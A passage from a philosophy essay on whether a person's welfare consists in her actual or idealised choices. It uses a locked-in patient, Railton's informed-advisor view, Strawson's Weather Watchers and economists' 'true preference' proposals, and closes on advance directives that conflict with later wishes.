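Giving her a different amount of power doesn't help. If a machine carried out her intentions directly, she could have it speak for her, and if she could bring about anything at all, she would cure herself. Either way, she would no longer have the problem that makes her want the device. This flaw is serious, since much of what matters to severely paralysed people matters to them because they are paralysed. The German patient would not have asked for software that saves whole phrases if he could have spoken. A theory adopted to take such people seriously would leave out many of the things they ask for.

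### Choosing for herself as she is

The usual repair comes from Peter Railton, who was concerned with knowledge and reasoning rather than movement. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his proposal from 1986. We imagine a man, A, and an improved version of him, A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons faultlessly. We then ask what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were back in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

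We can apply the same approach to ability. Let Ines+ be Ines with the power to move, and ask what Ines+ would choose for Ines, who can't. Ines+ doesn't need a spelling device, but she knows that Ines does, so she chooses the better one. She doesn't choose the running shoes, because Ines couldn't use them. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes the philosopher David Sobel's warning that without this separation we may lose or alter the reasons a person has precisely because he is not an ideal version of himself. Suikkanen explains that the separation works because the real person stays as she is in the situation we are evaluating, so changing her ideal version cannot change that situation.

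This does deal with the spelling device, but several worries remain. One is what Ines+ may choose from. Fred Feldman raised a dilemma of this kind against theories that define happiness by a life plan an ideal version of a person would make for her. According to Suikkanen's reply, *The advice models of happiness* (2019), Feldman argued that the plan will either contain only actions that are possible for the real person or include some that are not, and that both options have implausible consequences.

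The dilemma looks serious in Ines's case, but a choice-based theory has a fairly simple way out. If Ines+ may choose only things that Ines can do, she can choose only eye movements, and idealising gains nothing. If she may choose anything, she will choose a cure and nothing else. But Ines+ can choose among things that might happen to Ines, whoever brings them about, and compare them two at a time. She would choose a cure over the better device, the better device over the old one, and the old one over silence. The resulting ranking runs from the worst that could happen to Ines to the best.

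Suikkanen answers that the contents of the plan depend on what the person most fundamentally desires. This may be a good answer for a theory of happiness, but a defender of choice would have trouble adopting it, because the person's desires would then determine what her ideal version chooses.

Another worry is that people can want things for themselves that are not good for them. Rosati (1995) notes that only some of what a fully informed person would want herself to want is part of her own good, and that theories like Railton's therefore need a further restriction. The same must be true of what Ines+ would choose. She might choose for Ines to give her savings to an orphanage, just as the pizza giver chose to go without his slice. Even if we give Ines more power, we still need to separate choices that serve her from choices that serve something else she believes in.

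The most serious problem is that it is unclear why we should listen to Ines+. Suppose that Ines has got used to her life and mostly enjoys it. Ines+ can run and dance, and after a month of this she may find the thought of lying still so awful that she would rather Ines died. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would feel about it if she were leading a different one. If this is right, Ines+'s preferences carry no weight against Ines's when the two disagree, and when they agree, we could have just asked Ines.

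The best way to avoid disagreement is to have Ines+ exist for as short a time as possible. Imagine that Ines gains the use of one finger for ten seconds. She has two buttons in front of her, one that gets her the better spelling device and one that leaves her with the old one. She knows that whichever she presses, she will be completely unable to move the finger again. She has no time to fall in love with dancing, and she is choosing for herself as she will be a moment later. She presses the first button, and it is very natural to say that she chooses, or would choose, the better device.

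Even the ten-second version can fail for a few preferences. If Ines wants her daughter to come without being asked, she can't get that by pressing a button marked "daughter comes". She would again have to choose between complete histories. But the ten-second version handles most of what Ines wants, and it is probably the best version of idealising for ability. It works so well because only her finger has changed, so everything that explains why she presses one button and not the other was already there.

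### Creatures that never could act

Ines could once move, and she still knows what it is like to reach for a button. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson describes creatures that have never been able to move. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, and may long for the sun to come out or dread an approaching storm, but they are by nature incapable of any outward behaviour. Strawson uses them to argue against the view that a desire is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on his view, there might also be real people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act but not their feelings.

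Roelofs explicitly includes the Weather Watchers among the beings that matter morally, because he thinks a state that gives a being reasons to act matters even if the being can't act on those reasons. This seems right. If we could turn a hailstorm away from a field of terrified Weather Watchers without giving anything up, we should do it for their sake.

It is much harder to say what a Weather Watcher would choose than what Ines would. Ines could press a button if we reconnected a finger. A Weather Watcher would need a limb, a way of controlling it, and the ability to form intentions about using it, none of which it has ever had. We could connect these new parts so that it brought about whatever it dreaded, and it would then choose hail. We naturally assume instead that it would keep the hail off, because we reject that arrangement as perverse. But our only reason for calling it perverse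 is that the creature dreads hail, so we are using its feelings to decide what it would choose.

If we gave a stone the power to choose, its choices would depend entirely on the kind of mind we put into it, so they wouldn't show that stones have preferences. Strawson has a rule that excludes such cases, which Milligan reports and accepts. It says that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan says he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body has no such disposition, even though it would applaud if somebody arranged it into Milligan.

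Milligan adds that the conditions can't include a change in what someone finds desirable. Otherwise we could say that Gandhi had a disposition to mass murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable. We had reason earlier to let Ines learn that her finger works, but any sensible version of idealising for ability must leave her goals as they are, because if we changed those too, we would learn nothing about her.

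Strawson's rule excludes stones and includes Ines, who is already an agent, but the Weather Watchers are a problem for it. If an agent is something that can act outwardly, then giving them the power to act turns them into agents, which the rule forbids. They would then have no hypothetical choices, and a theory on which welfare consists only in such choices would put them in the same class as the stone. One could reply that they are agents of a sort because they act mentally. Chalmers considers Weather Watchers even more extreme than Strawson's, with neither feelings nor motivation, and mentions that they might still perform mental actions such as judging. But a creature that decides to think about clouds has not chosen between sun and hail, and we would still have to infer from its longing or dread which it would choose.

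### What makes a hypothetical choice true

So something in a being's present mind must make it true that it would choose one thing over another. Defenders of choice face a dilemma about what this is.

Suppose a feeling, a felt desire or a judgement explains why Ines would press the button for her daughter's visit. She longs for the visit and thinks it would do them both good. Then the choice she would make seems to be only evidence of what matters. Imagine that the only implant that could restore her finger would also make her indifferent to her family as soon as it was switched on. Then it is false that Ines would choose the visit if she could move. But the implant is never switched on, so she still longs for her daughter, and the visit matters to her exactly as much as it would if the implant did not exist. If the implant would instead give her a passion for marbles, it would be true that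 she would choose marbles if she could move, but a bag of marbles would still do nothing for her today.

One could rightly respond that these implants alter Ines's mind, which we were supposed to leave as it is. But the reason for leaving it as it is now is that it already contains what counts. Heathwood, who is inclined to reject every kind of idealisation, can explain why the visit matters just by saying that it appeals to Ines, without mentioning implants or buttons.

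Alternatively, Ines may already have an intention or plan that makes it true that she would choose something if her body allowed it. She may have resolved to finish translating a novel, dictated a schedule to her carer and turned down other work. If she would go on with the novel as soon as she could type, that is because she has already decided to. Choice then keeps a role of its own, since an intention is neither a feeling nor a judgement. But this intention is actual, so we need to ask what she would do with a better body only to find out whether she has the intention.

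This option brings back the original difficulty. People mostly don't form intentions about what they believe they can't do, so Ines has fewer intentions than Paul. If intentions were a large part of welfare, she would again have much less at stake. She may have some conditional plans, such as going to Lisbon if doctors ever find a cure. But she probably hasn't made a plan for every power she lacks, and a Weather Watcher that has never heard of acting can't plan to stop the hail. Intentions that no feeling, desire or judgement supports, such as the intention to take home one tin of soup rather than an identical one, also seemed to have little or no weight when we looked at them.

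One could also say that some beings are just disposed to choose certain things, and that nothing further makes it true that they would choose them. This is possible, but such beings would be like Radio Man, and few people will want to base a theory of welfare on dispositions like his.

### The defender's best answer

I think many defenders would agree that the most promising answer is that feelings, desires and judgements don't settle what a person is in favour of. Somebody may feel drawn to two options, see good in both, and still have to choose between them. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Swinburne on Desire* (2008), separates desires, which are natural inclinations, from trying, the active element in every action. He warns that if we ignore the difference, we will suppose that a man can no more help what he does than he can help what he desires.

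It seems that Ines can seldom try to do anything and a Weather Watcher never can, but Roughley's account of wanting suggests a way to take a side without trying. He thinks that wanting something is having an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that ...". To want is to set a standard for the world. A person usually then acts to meet the standard and is pleased when the world meets it, but Roughley considers these typical effects of wanting, not part of what it is. Cleaners want to empty an office bin because they have accepted a standard that their boss gave them, even though they don't look forward to emptying it and haven't been suffering at the thought of it being full.

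The defender can therefore say that Ines has already taken a side in favour of her daughter's visit, and that this makes it true that she would press the button. Taking a side requires no muscles, so her welfare range is as wide as Paul's. Unlike an intention, it can concern tumours and the weather. It is present in her now, so no implant or cure can interfere with it, and the conditional fallacy doesn't arise. Stones are excluded because Roughley holds that a being can set a standard only if it has beliefs, and so has some conception of what it is for things to be the case.

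Two of Roughley's objections also support this move. He directs them at the view that wanting something is being disposed to enjoy it, but they apply equally to a theory about what people would choose. The first is that people usually know directly what they want. If wanting a visit were only a matter of what Ines would do with a working finger, she would have to predict her own behaviour to find out that she wanted one. The second is that people may be disposed to enjoy dishes they have never heard of, but that disposition doesn't make them look for the dishes. An attitude that Ines actually has can explain both how she knows what she wants and why she spends twenty minutes spelling out an invitation.

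This explains well what makes the hypothetical choice true, but it is much less clear that it gives choice any weight of its own. Roughley imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, which can neither act nor feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and silently note whether it meets them. He wants to show that wanting is possible without feeling, not that such creatures have welfare, and he admits that the practice would seem pointless to us. If one of them sets the standard "sun" without believing that sun would be better, and it rains, the creature seems to have lost no more than the being with choices alone lost when its bridge fell.

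The answer is more persuasive about Ines, who does have feelings. Suppose her daughter is offered a job abroad. Ines longs for her to stay and longs just as much for her to have the career she has worked for. She can't tell which would be better, and nobody has asked for her opinion. One night she chooses, in her own mind, to let her daughter go. In the morning her daughter, who knows nothing of this, turns the job down. Some people will feel that Ines has lost something besides the career, which she wanted no more than she wanted her daughter's company. If they are right, choice matters a little, even to someone who is paralysed. But it is hard to be sure that Ines chose without coming to think, at least slightly, that going was better.

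## Better-informed choice and actual choice

When Ines decided in the night that her daughter should take the job abroad, she knew very little about it, and she would have decided the other way if she had known that the firm was about to go bankrupt. Many philosophers think that choices made in ignorance don't settle what is good for the chooser, and that we should ask instead what people would choose if they knew more or reasoned better. One difficulty is that idealising for information changes the mind rather than the body. Ines would clearly still be Ines if she had a working finger, but it is less clear who she would be if she knew everything.

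### From Sidgwick to Railton

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. For such cases, Henry Sidgwick suggested identifying a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The forecast must be emotional too because the woman may already know that marriage means thousands of breakfasts together without knowing how dreary they would be with this man.

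Sidgwick's definition also depends on how strongly she would desire the thing if she judged that she could get it by voluntary action. So he idealised for ability as well, at least slightly. This would help Ines, who has given up thinking about walks to the bakery. Sidgwick did not endorse the view in the end, but it influenced others.

John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that a person's good depends on the long-term plan he would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry the plan out. The person would choose this plan because it would best realise his more fundamental desires, so his good depends largely on those desires, even though the theory is stated in terms of choice. Rawls accepted that this could have strange results, such as that counting the blades of grass in park squares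 would be good for a gifted man if he really wanted to do that above all else.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tested desires by "cognitive psychotherapy" rather than reflection. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without anyone praising, blaming or bribing her. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four. His aversion is irrational if it would fade when he repeatedly pictured how friendly most dogs are. Otherwise it is rational, however much he regrets it. He doesn't choose whether it fades, so Brandt's test applies to desires and aversions much more than to choices.

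Peter Railton's version, in which a perfectly informed self chooses for the actual person, has become the standard. *Moral Realism* (1986) illustrates it with Lonnie, a miserable traveller in a foreign country who craves milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his perfectly informed self, knows all this. He also knows how little Lonnie likes the thought of clear liquids, but he would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear liquids, not milk, are good for Lonnie.

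Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the liquids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want them for him, but the liquids are not good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want them. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and judges that it has a one-in-five probability of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics make the probability one in five, and her judgement only reflects it.

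This makes it harder to defend choice with Railton's theory. If better-informed choices are like the physicist's judgement, they are excellent evidence of what is good for people but don't make anything good. A defender of choice could reject this part of the theory and insist that the informed choice itself makes things good. She would then have to explain why Lonnie's dehydration matters only because an imaginary person would take it into account.

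Lonnie learns without ever meeting Lonnie-Plus. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, a clear fizzy drink, in a shop window, drinks two lukewarm bottles, and gradually recovers. After several more trips he has come to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks that people's wants often adjust to their interests through this kind of trial and error, and that we should therefore expect people to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, especially as they gain experience. But he doesn't think the process is reliable, because someone can live an entire life without recognising some of his most basic interests.

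### Whether one mind can compare every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable, and David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb made related criticisms around the same time. They assumed, as Sidgwick had, that the ideal chooser needs to know what each option would be like. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare the several people she might have kissed first, a person would have to know what each first kiss would have been like for her. But once she has experienced one, she can no longer experience another as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

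Being fully informed is harder still when the choice is between whole lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could survey all the lives open to her. Suppose a woman could become either a contemplative nun or a currency trader. She would have to find long silences absorbing to know the nun's life from the inside, but she would probably have to find them intolerable to know the trader's, and it is hard to see how one person could do both at once. Greater mental powers may not help. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel argues that the limits they would remove play a "fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, someone who could foresee exactly how every friendship would turn out might not see much point in trust.

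The ideal chooser could live the lives one after another, forgetting each before she starts the next and leaving a written report. She would then have an authentic first kiss in each life. But somebody has to compare the reports, and ecstatic reports from the nun and the trader are much like reports from two different women. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard's defence of the view that comparing welfare within one life raises the same problem as comparing it between people. If that view is right, we would need to know how to compare Ines's welfare with Paul's before we could tell which of Ines's possible lives is best for her.

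Railton anticipated some of this. He notes that we are fairly confident about how small changes in belief would affect people's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Perhaps we can add up such small changes until we reach someone who knows everything. Railton admits that this works only if the order in which people learn things makes no difference in the end, and calls that a big "if". The example of the first kiss suggests that the order sometimes makes a great deal of difference.

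A more modest reply drops the requirement of complete knowledge. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about the options she faces. How much information is enough may depend on the person and the choice. Fumagalli thinks the usual objections damage theories based on ideal preferences and theories based on whatever people happen to prefer, but not theories based on informed preferences.

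This seems right about Lonnie, who can choose well between milk and water without knowing what it would be like to be a nun. It helps less when the options would change the chooser herself, as a career can and paralysis certainly can.

### Why correct the attitudes that make things good?

David Enoch raised a different worry in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel discusses at length. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be no point in correcting it. Enoch thinks people who equate welfare with what we would want under better conditions face the same problem. If our attitudes make things good for us, he sees no reason to correct them. Correcting them could make them more accurate only if there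 were already a fact about what is good for us that our attitudes didn't create.

One could answer that idealising is justified because it gives the right results, as in the example of the doomed marriage. Enoch replies that many theories could be made to fit those results, so we need some further reason to accept this one. He is also not satisfied by the observation that people trust their desires more after vividly imagining what they are about to choose. He thinks they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that value is there to be discovered. He makes an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that this exception covers many of the best-known defenders of idealisation.

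Sobel's main answer compares informing people about their options to running an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour somebody likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between samples, change the order of the flavours, and make sure she isn't tasting her toothpaste. These steps help her judge each flavour by how it actually tastes. We can take them without knowing which flavour she will pick, and without believing that one is better for her whatever she thinks of it. Informing people likewise gives them an accurate idea of what each option is like. A desire based on a false idea of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. Sobel adds that someone who only wanted to rig a theory to give the expected answers would be unlikely to choose an ideal self whose preferences are so hard to find out.

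This answers Enoch well, at least about tastes. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey has since argued that both sides overlook how many roles idealisation can play.

It is less clear how much the answer helps a theory about choice. Some corrections are easy to justify. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix petrol with tonic because he believes the petrol is gin. He has not chosen to drink petrol in any sense that a defender of choice needs to respect. But the tasting does more than prevent mix-ups between flavours. A customer may deliberately order pistachio without knowing how it tastes. If choice counted simply because it is choice, her order should have as much authority as one made after a sample. We trust the order made after a sample more because her enjoyment guides it.

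A defender could reply that people also need to know about things they will never experience, such as what will happen to their children after they die. That is true, and Sobel's account allows for it. But when a mother learns that a trust fund would make her children quarrel and decides against it, this fact changes her choice because she cares about them. It still isn't obvious that her choice adds anything to that concern.

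### Advice from a stranger

James Griffin points out that if he fully appreciated all the things he could want, he would want very different things, but he might not be glad to get them now. An expert version of him might love caviar, but giving it to him today wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't trained his palate. Fanciullo makes the same complaint about economic theories based on satisfying the preferences people would have if they were perfectly rational. Satisfying those preferences might leave the actual people indifferent or even deeply upset.

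Railton's version avoids the problem with caviar, because Griffin's ideal self knows that the actual Griffin would hate it. But the ideal self may not be kind. Heathwood imagines one who finds the real person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and would rather be shot than be like that again. The obvious remedy is to require the ideal self to want what is good for the real person. But that makes the theory circular, because it then defines what is good for a person as what someone who wants what is good for her would want her to have.

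Even a kind adviser may lack authority. Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, according to Kurt Norlin's 1995 review of her article. Robert Noggle similarly says in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that we shouldn't judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. Rosati also thinks that people have ideals about what sort of person to be, and that these can conflict with their present motives. So if a theory imagines a woman with more facts but identifies her with her present motives, the adviser it describes may be the wrong one. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count her ideals among her motives. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell us which should prevail when her ideals conflict with her other motives.

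Sobel thinks critics exaggerate how alien good advice is. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may have no desire for it, but if she would love it, it suits her already. People who visit a new town ask the locals where to eat, and nobody finds the resulting desires threatening. This is a good reply when the person will recognise the benefit once she has it. It doesn't apply to the caviar example, or to an ideal self whose preferences the real person would never come to share.

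### Doing without idealisation

Heathwood thinks we can handle most of the original examples without an ideal self. On his account, the cherry pie is good in itself but bad on balance for the allergic man. This doesn't require that the man would lose his craving if he knew about the allergy, and he might well keep it. We also don't have to decide how much an ideal self should know or why we should listen to it.

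Sobel has an example that looks harder. He has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but he would love it. If only actual desires count, pineapple apparently can't be good for him. The solution is to count the desires he has in the situation we are evaluating. If he eats the pineapple, he will want it as he eats it, and it will be good for him. Eden Lin (2019) defends such a view, Same World Subjectivism, on which the value for a person of what happens in a possible situation depends on her attitudes in that same situation. The woman who marries her sweetheart will soon detest the breakfasts, so the theory can explain why the marriage is bad for her without imagining her with a perfect forecast.

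If Heathwood and Lin are right, information matters because it helps people predict which options will contain things they like and want when the time comes. A well-informed choice is then usually a better choice, but it is better because of what it leads to.

A defender of choice can't easily adopt the same solution. She would have to count the choices people make within each situation, so that the marriage is bad because the wife would later choose to leave. But many situations give people no opportunity to choose, and locked-in syndrome is an extreme example. We would again have to ask what Ines would choose if she could act, which raises the same difficulties as before.

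### True preferences in economics

Economists came to the same dispute through a more practical problem. If choices reveal preferences, they should be consistent, but often they aren't. *Which choices merit deference?* (Ferreira 2022) mentions that how much people save for retirement can depend on whether they have to opt in to a pension plan or opt out of it. That difference seems unlikely to change what is good for them.

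One popular response is that people have true or "latent" preferences, which they would act on if they made no mistakes, and that a policy is good for them if it satisfies these. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" in each of us with consistent preferences. Fumagalli reconstructs the objection as a dilemma. If these preferences are supposed to be real attitudes, psychology gives us no general reason to believe in them. If they are merely what someone would prefer under different conditions, they may have little to do with her welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further and says that a self with a radically different brain is somebody else, and so can't judge his welfare.

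Fumagalli answers that we can say which preferences are well informed and consistent without claiming that anyone has a rational agent inside her. An informed preference can be one that meets certain conditions, whatever psychological process produced it. This is surely correct, and it answers the part of the objection about an inner rational agent. He also argues that such preferences are closely enough connected to welfare, because satisfying them tends to serve people better than satisfying confused ones. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with and less money.

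However, this second reply fits poorly with the theory he is defending, which holds that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. If we recommend these preferences because they tend to lead to better results, we are treating them as more reliable indicators of welfare. Their reliability is a good reason for an economist to use them, but it supports the view that they are evidence of welfare at least as well as the view that satisfying them constitutes welfare.

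Others try to use only actual choices. Ferreira describes Norah, who is asked on Monday which snack she would like in a week and picks an apple. A week later, when she can have either immediately, she picks a Snickers bar. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Norah has chosen each snack over the other, so their rule doesn't rank either above the other. The more choices we observe, the more often the rule will fail to rank two options. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to set aside suspect choices, which requires some evidence besides choice.

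A second rule counts only choices made after rational deliberation. If hunger makes Norah impulsive and choosing a week ahead lets her think, this rule favours the apple. But people also deliberate badly, and a week is long enough for someone to change her mind for good reasons.

Ferreira himself proposes asking Norah, at the time when we want to evaluate her welfare, which choice she would want herself to make, and deferring to the choice she confirms. If she says she would want to pick the Snickers bar, it counts as better for her, even though she chose it on impulse. A smoker who wishes he didn't smoke does not confirm his smoking, so a policy that nudges him to quit doesn't override anything he endorses. Ferreira argues that respecting people's sovereignty means respecting the choices they want respected, and that confirmed choices also fit better with people's values and leave them with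 less regret. He doesn't claim the method is infallible, since people may be dishonest or swayed by the wording of a question, and he offers it only as a way of estimating welfare, not as a theory of what welfare is.

This is attractive as a practical method because it requires neither an omniscient self nor an official to decide which of Norah's moods is the real one. But her two choices cancel out, and her opinion about them breaks the tie. An opinion that she was right to take the Snickers bar is a belief-like preference. So the proposal preserves actual choice by letting the chooser's judgement decide which of her choices count.

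### Preferring death and then choosing life

Suppose Ines read about locked-in syndrome at 40, when she was healthy, and signed a directive refusing treatment if she developed it. A stroke later left her locked in, and her doctors kept her alive because nobody had found the directive. Eight years after the stroke, she gets pneumonia and spells out that she wants antibiotics.

Conflicts like this are realistic. *Stable value sets, psychological well-being, and the disability paradox* (2013) explains that severely disabled people tend to report higher well-being than others expect. To others, their lives may seem not worth living, and people can rely on that impression when they write directives or decide for relatives. Most people with ALS refuse a breathing tube, yet the ventilated patients in the Polish study, most of whom had received one in an emergency, said they would choose it again.

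Ines can decide for herself and is entitled to change her mind, so it is fairly clear that the doctors should give her the antibiotics. *Stable value sets* warns against treating a brain-injured patient's unexpected choice as evidence that she is unable to decide, because people have used that reasoning to silence patients whom nobody would have doubted if they had chosen as expected. But Ines's right to decide doesn't show which of her choices was better for her.

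The best argument for trusting Ines's later choice is that it is better informed. John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two things is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Ines has lived for decades as a healthy woman and eight years as a paralysed one, but at 40 she knew only health. She is now like Lonnie after several trips abroad, who has tried both the milk and the alternative. At 40 she probably made the common mistake of picturing only the first day, rather than an ordinary Thursday seven years later with her daughter on the way.

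The paralysed woman has not experienced death, so she cannot compare it firsthand with her life. This may not matter much, because if death contains no experience at all, it may be enough for her to know whether her life is good or bad. Her knowledge is also limited in a less obvious way, because she has got used to paralysis and can no longer feel the horror of the first month. Somebody deciding whether to go through it all should take that month into account. The healthy woman's forecast may have been quite accurate about the beginning and wrong only about what followed.

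Experience of locked-in syndrome also doesn't always lead people to choose life. When Tony Nicklinson asked for the right to die, he knew the condition about as well as Ines does. Anyone who trusts her choice because of her experience should give his choice the same weight.

A sceptic will reply that Ines has changed without becoming better informed. People with severe injuries often adjust their values and expectations, which psychologists call response shift. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* shows why such changes are a problem for theories based on preferences, even when the preferences are informed and rational. In its example, Paul (not Ines's neighbour) is an artist who thinks a life devoted to art is superior to a life in banking, even a successful one in which he has a banker's values. On a scale where 0 is the worst outcome by his present values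 and 1 the best, he might place that banker's life at 0.3 and life as a struggling artist at 0.8. If he became a successful banker with a banker's values, he might place the banker's life at 1. Both ratings of that life already assume full information, so more facts would not help him.

Voorhoeve sees serious problems with using either number. If we use the later one, we ignore Paul's present interest in what he will come to care about, which is part of being committed to art or to a person. If we use the earlier one, we judge the banker by values that have become foreign to him. Voorhoeve therefore suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks would recognise. He also notes that we may have grounds to discount the later view if it results from coercion, damaged thinking or unduly limiting circumstances.

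Few circumstances are more limiting than Ines's, and perhaps she is content only because she has learned to expect little, as Jayamma seemed to have done at the brick kiln. But this possibility matters more for some comparisons than for others. If Ines said that she was as well off as before her stroke, we might wonder whether she had lowered her standards. She would also presumably accept a cure at once, much as Jayamma would take a better job. But neither lowered standards nor a wish for a cure would suggest that she would be better off dead, since people who make the best of a bad situation can be right that it is much better than nothing.

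The French surveys also provide some evidence that patients have not simply become content with whatever happens to them. Their ratings varied with things that plainly matter, such as whether they could speak again, which we wouldn't expect if adaptation had made the ratings worthless.

We could imagine telling Ines the truth when she was 40, to separate ignorance from a real conflict of values. She learns how frightening the first months would be, how patients rate their lives, how often they are in pain, and that she would eventually be glad to be alive. If she then tears up the directive, it was based on a mistake. But she might say that she believes every word and would still rather die than become a person who is satisfied with so little. She would then be in Paul's position, so no further information would settle the matter.

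Even then, it is hard to believe that the antibiotics would be bad for Ines at 48. She enjoys her days, wants more of them and thinks they are worth having. The only consideration against the antibiotics is a preference she no longer holds. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* would give that preference no weight, since it concerns a life she was not yet leading. That may be too strong. If a surgeon secretly altered her brain so that she was pleased with everything, we might want to know what she would have thought beforehand. But Ines adapted slowly, with her judgement intact, by finding out what was still possible.

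The economists' rules are not much help in deciding between Ines's choice at 40 and her choice at 48. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no answer if we count both choices. A rule that favours deliberation gives none either, since she may have thought just as carefully at 40 as at 48. Ferreira's rule gives the answer that seems right, but only if we ask her now, because at 40 she would have confirmed the directive. A later confirmation has more authority only if we have some reason to prefer the later point of view, and the best reason is that she can now feel what her life is like.

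The conflict is hardest to resolve for patients who can't tell anyone what they want. Researchers have proposed using brain scans to find out whether people who are aware but unresponsive can make medical decisions. Until someone can ask such a patient, an advance directive may be the only record of what she chose. Her authority over her own treatment can be a good reason to follow it. But she signed it without knowing what her life would be like, so it is weak evidence that she is better off dead.
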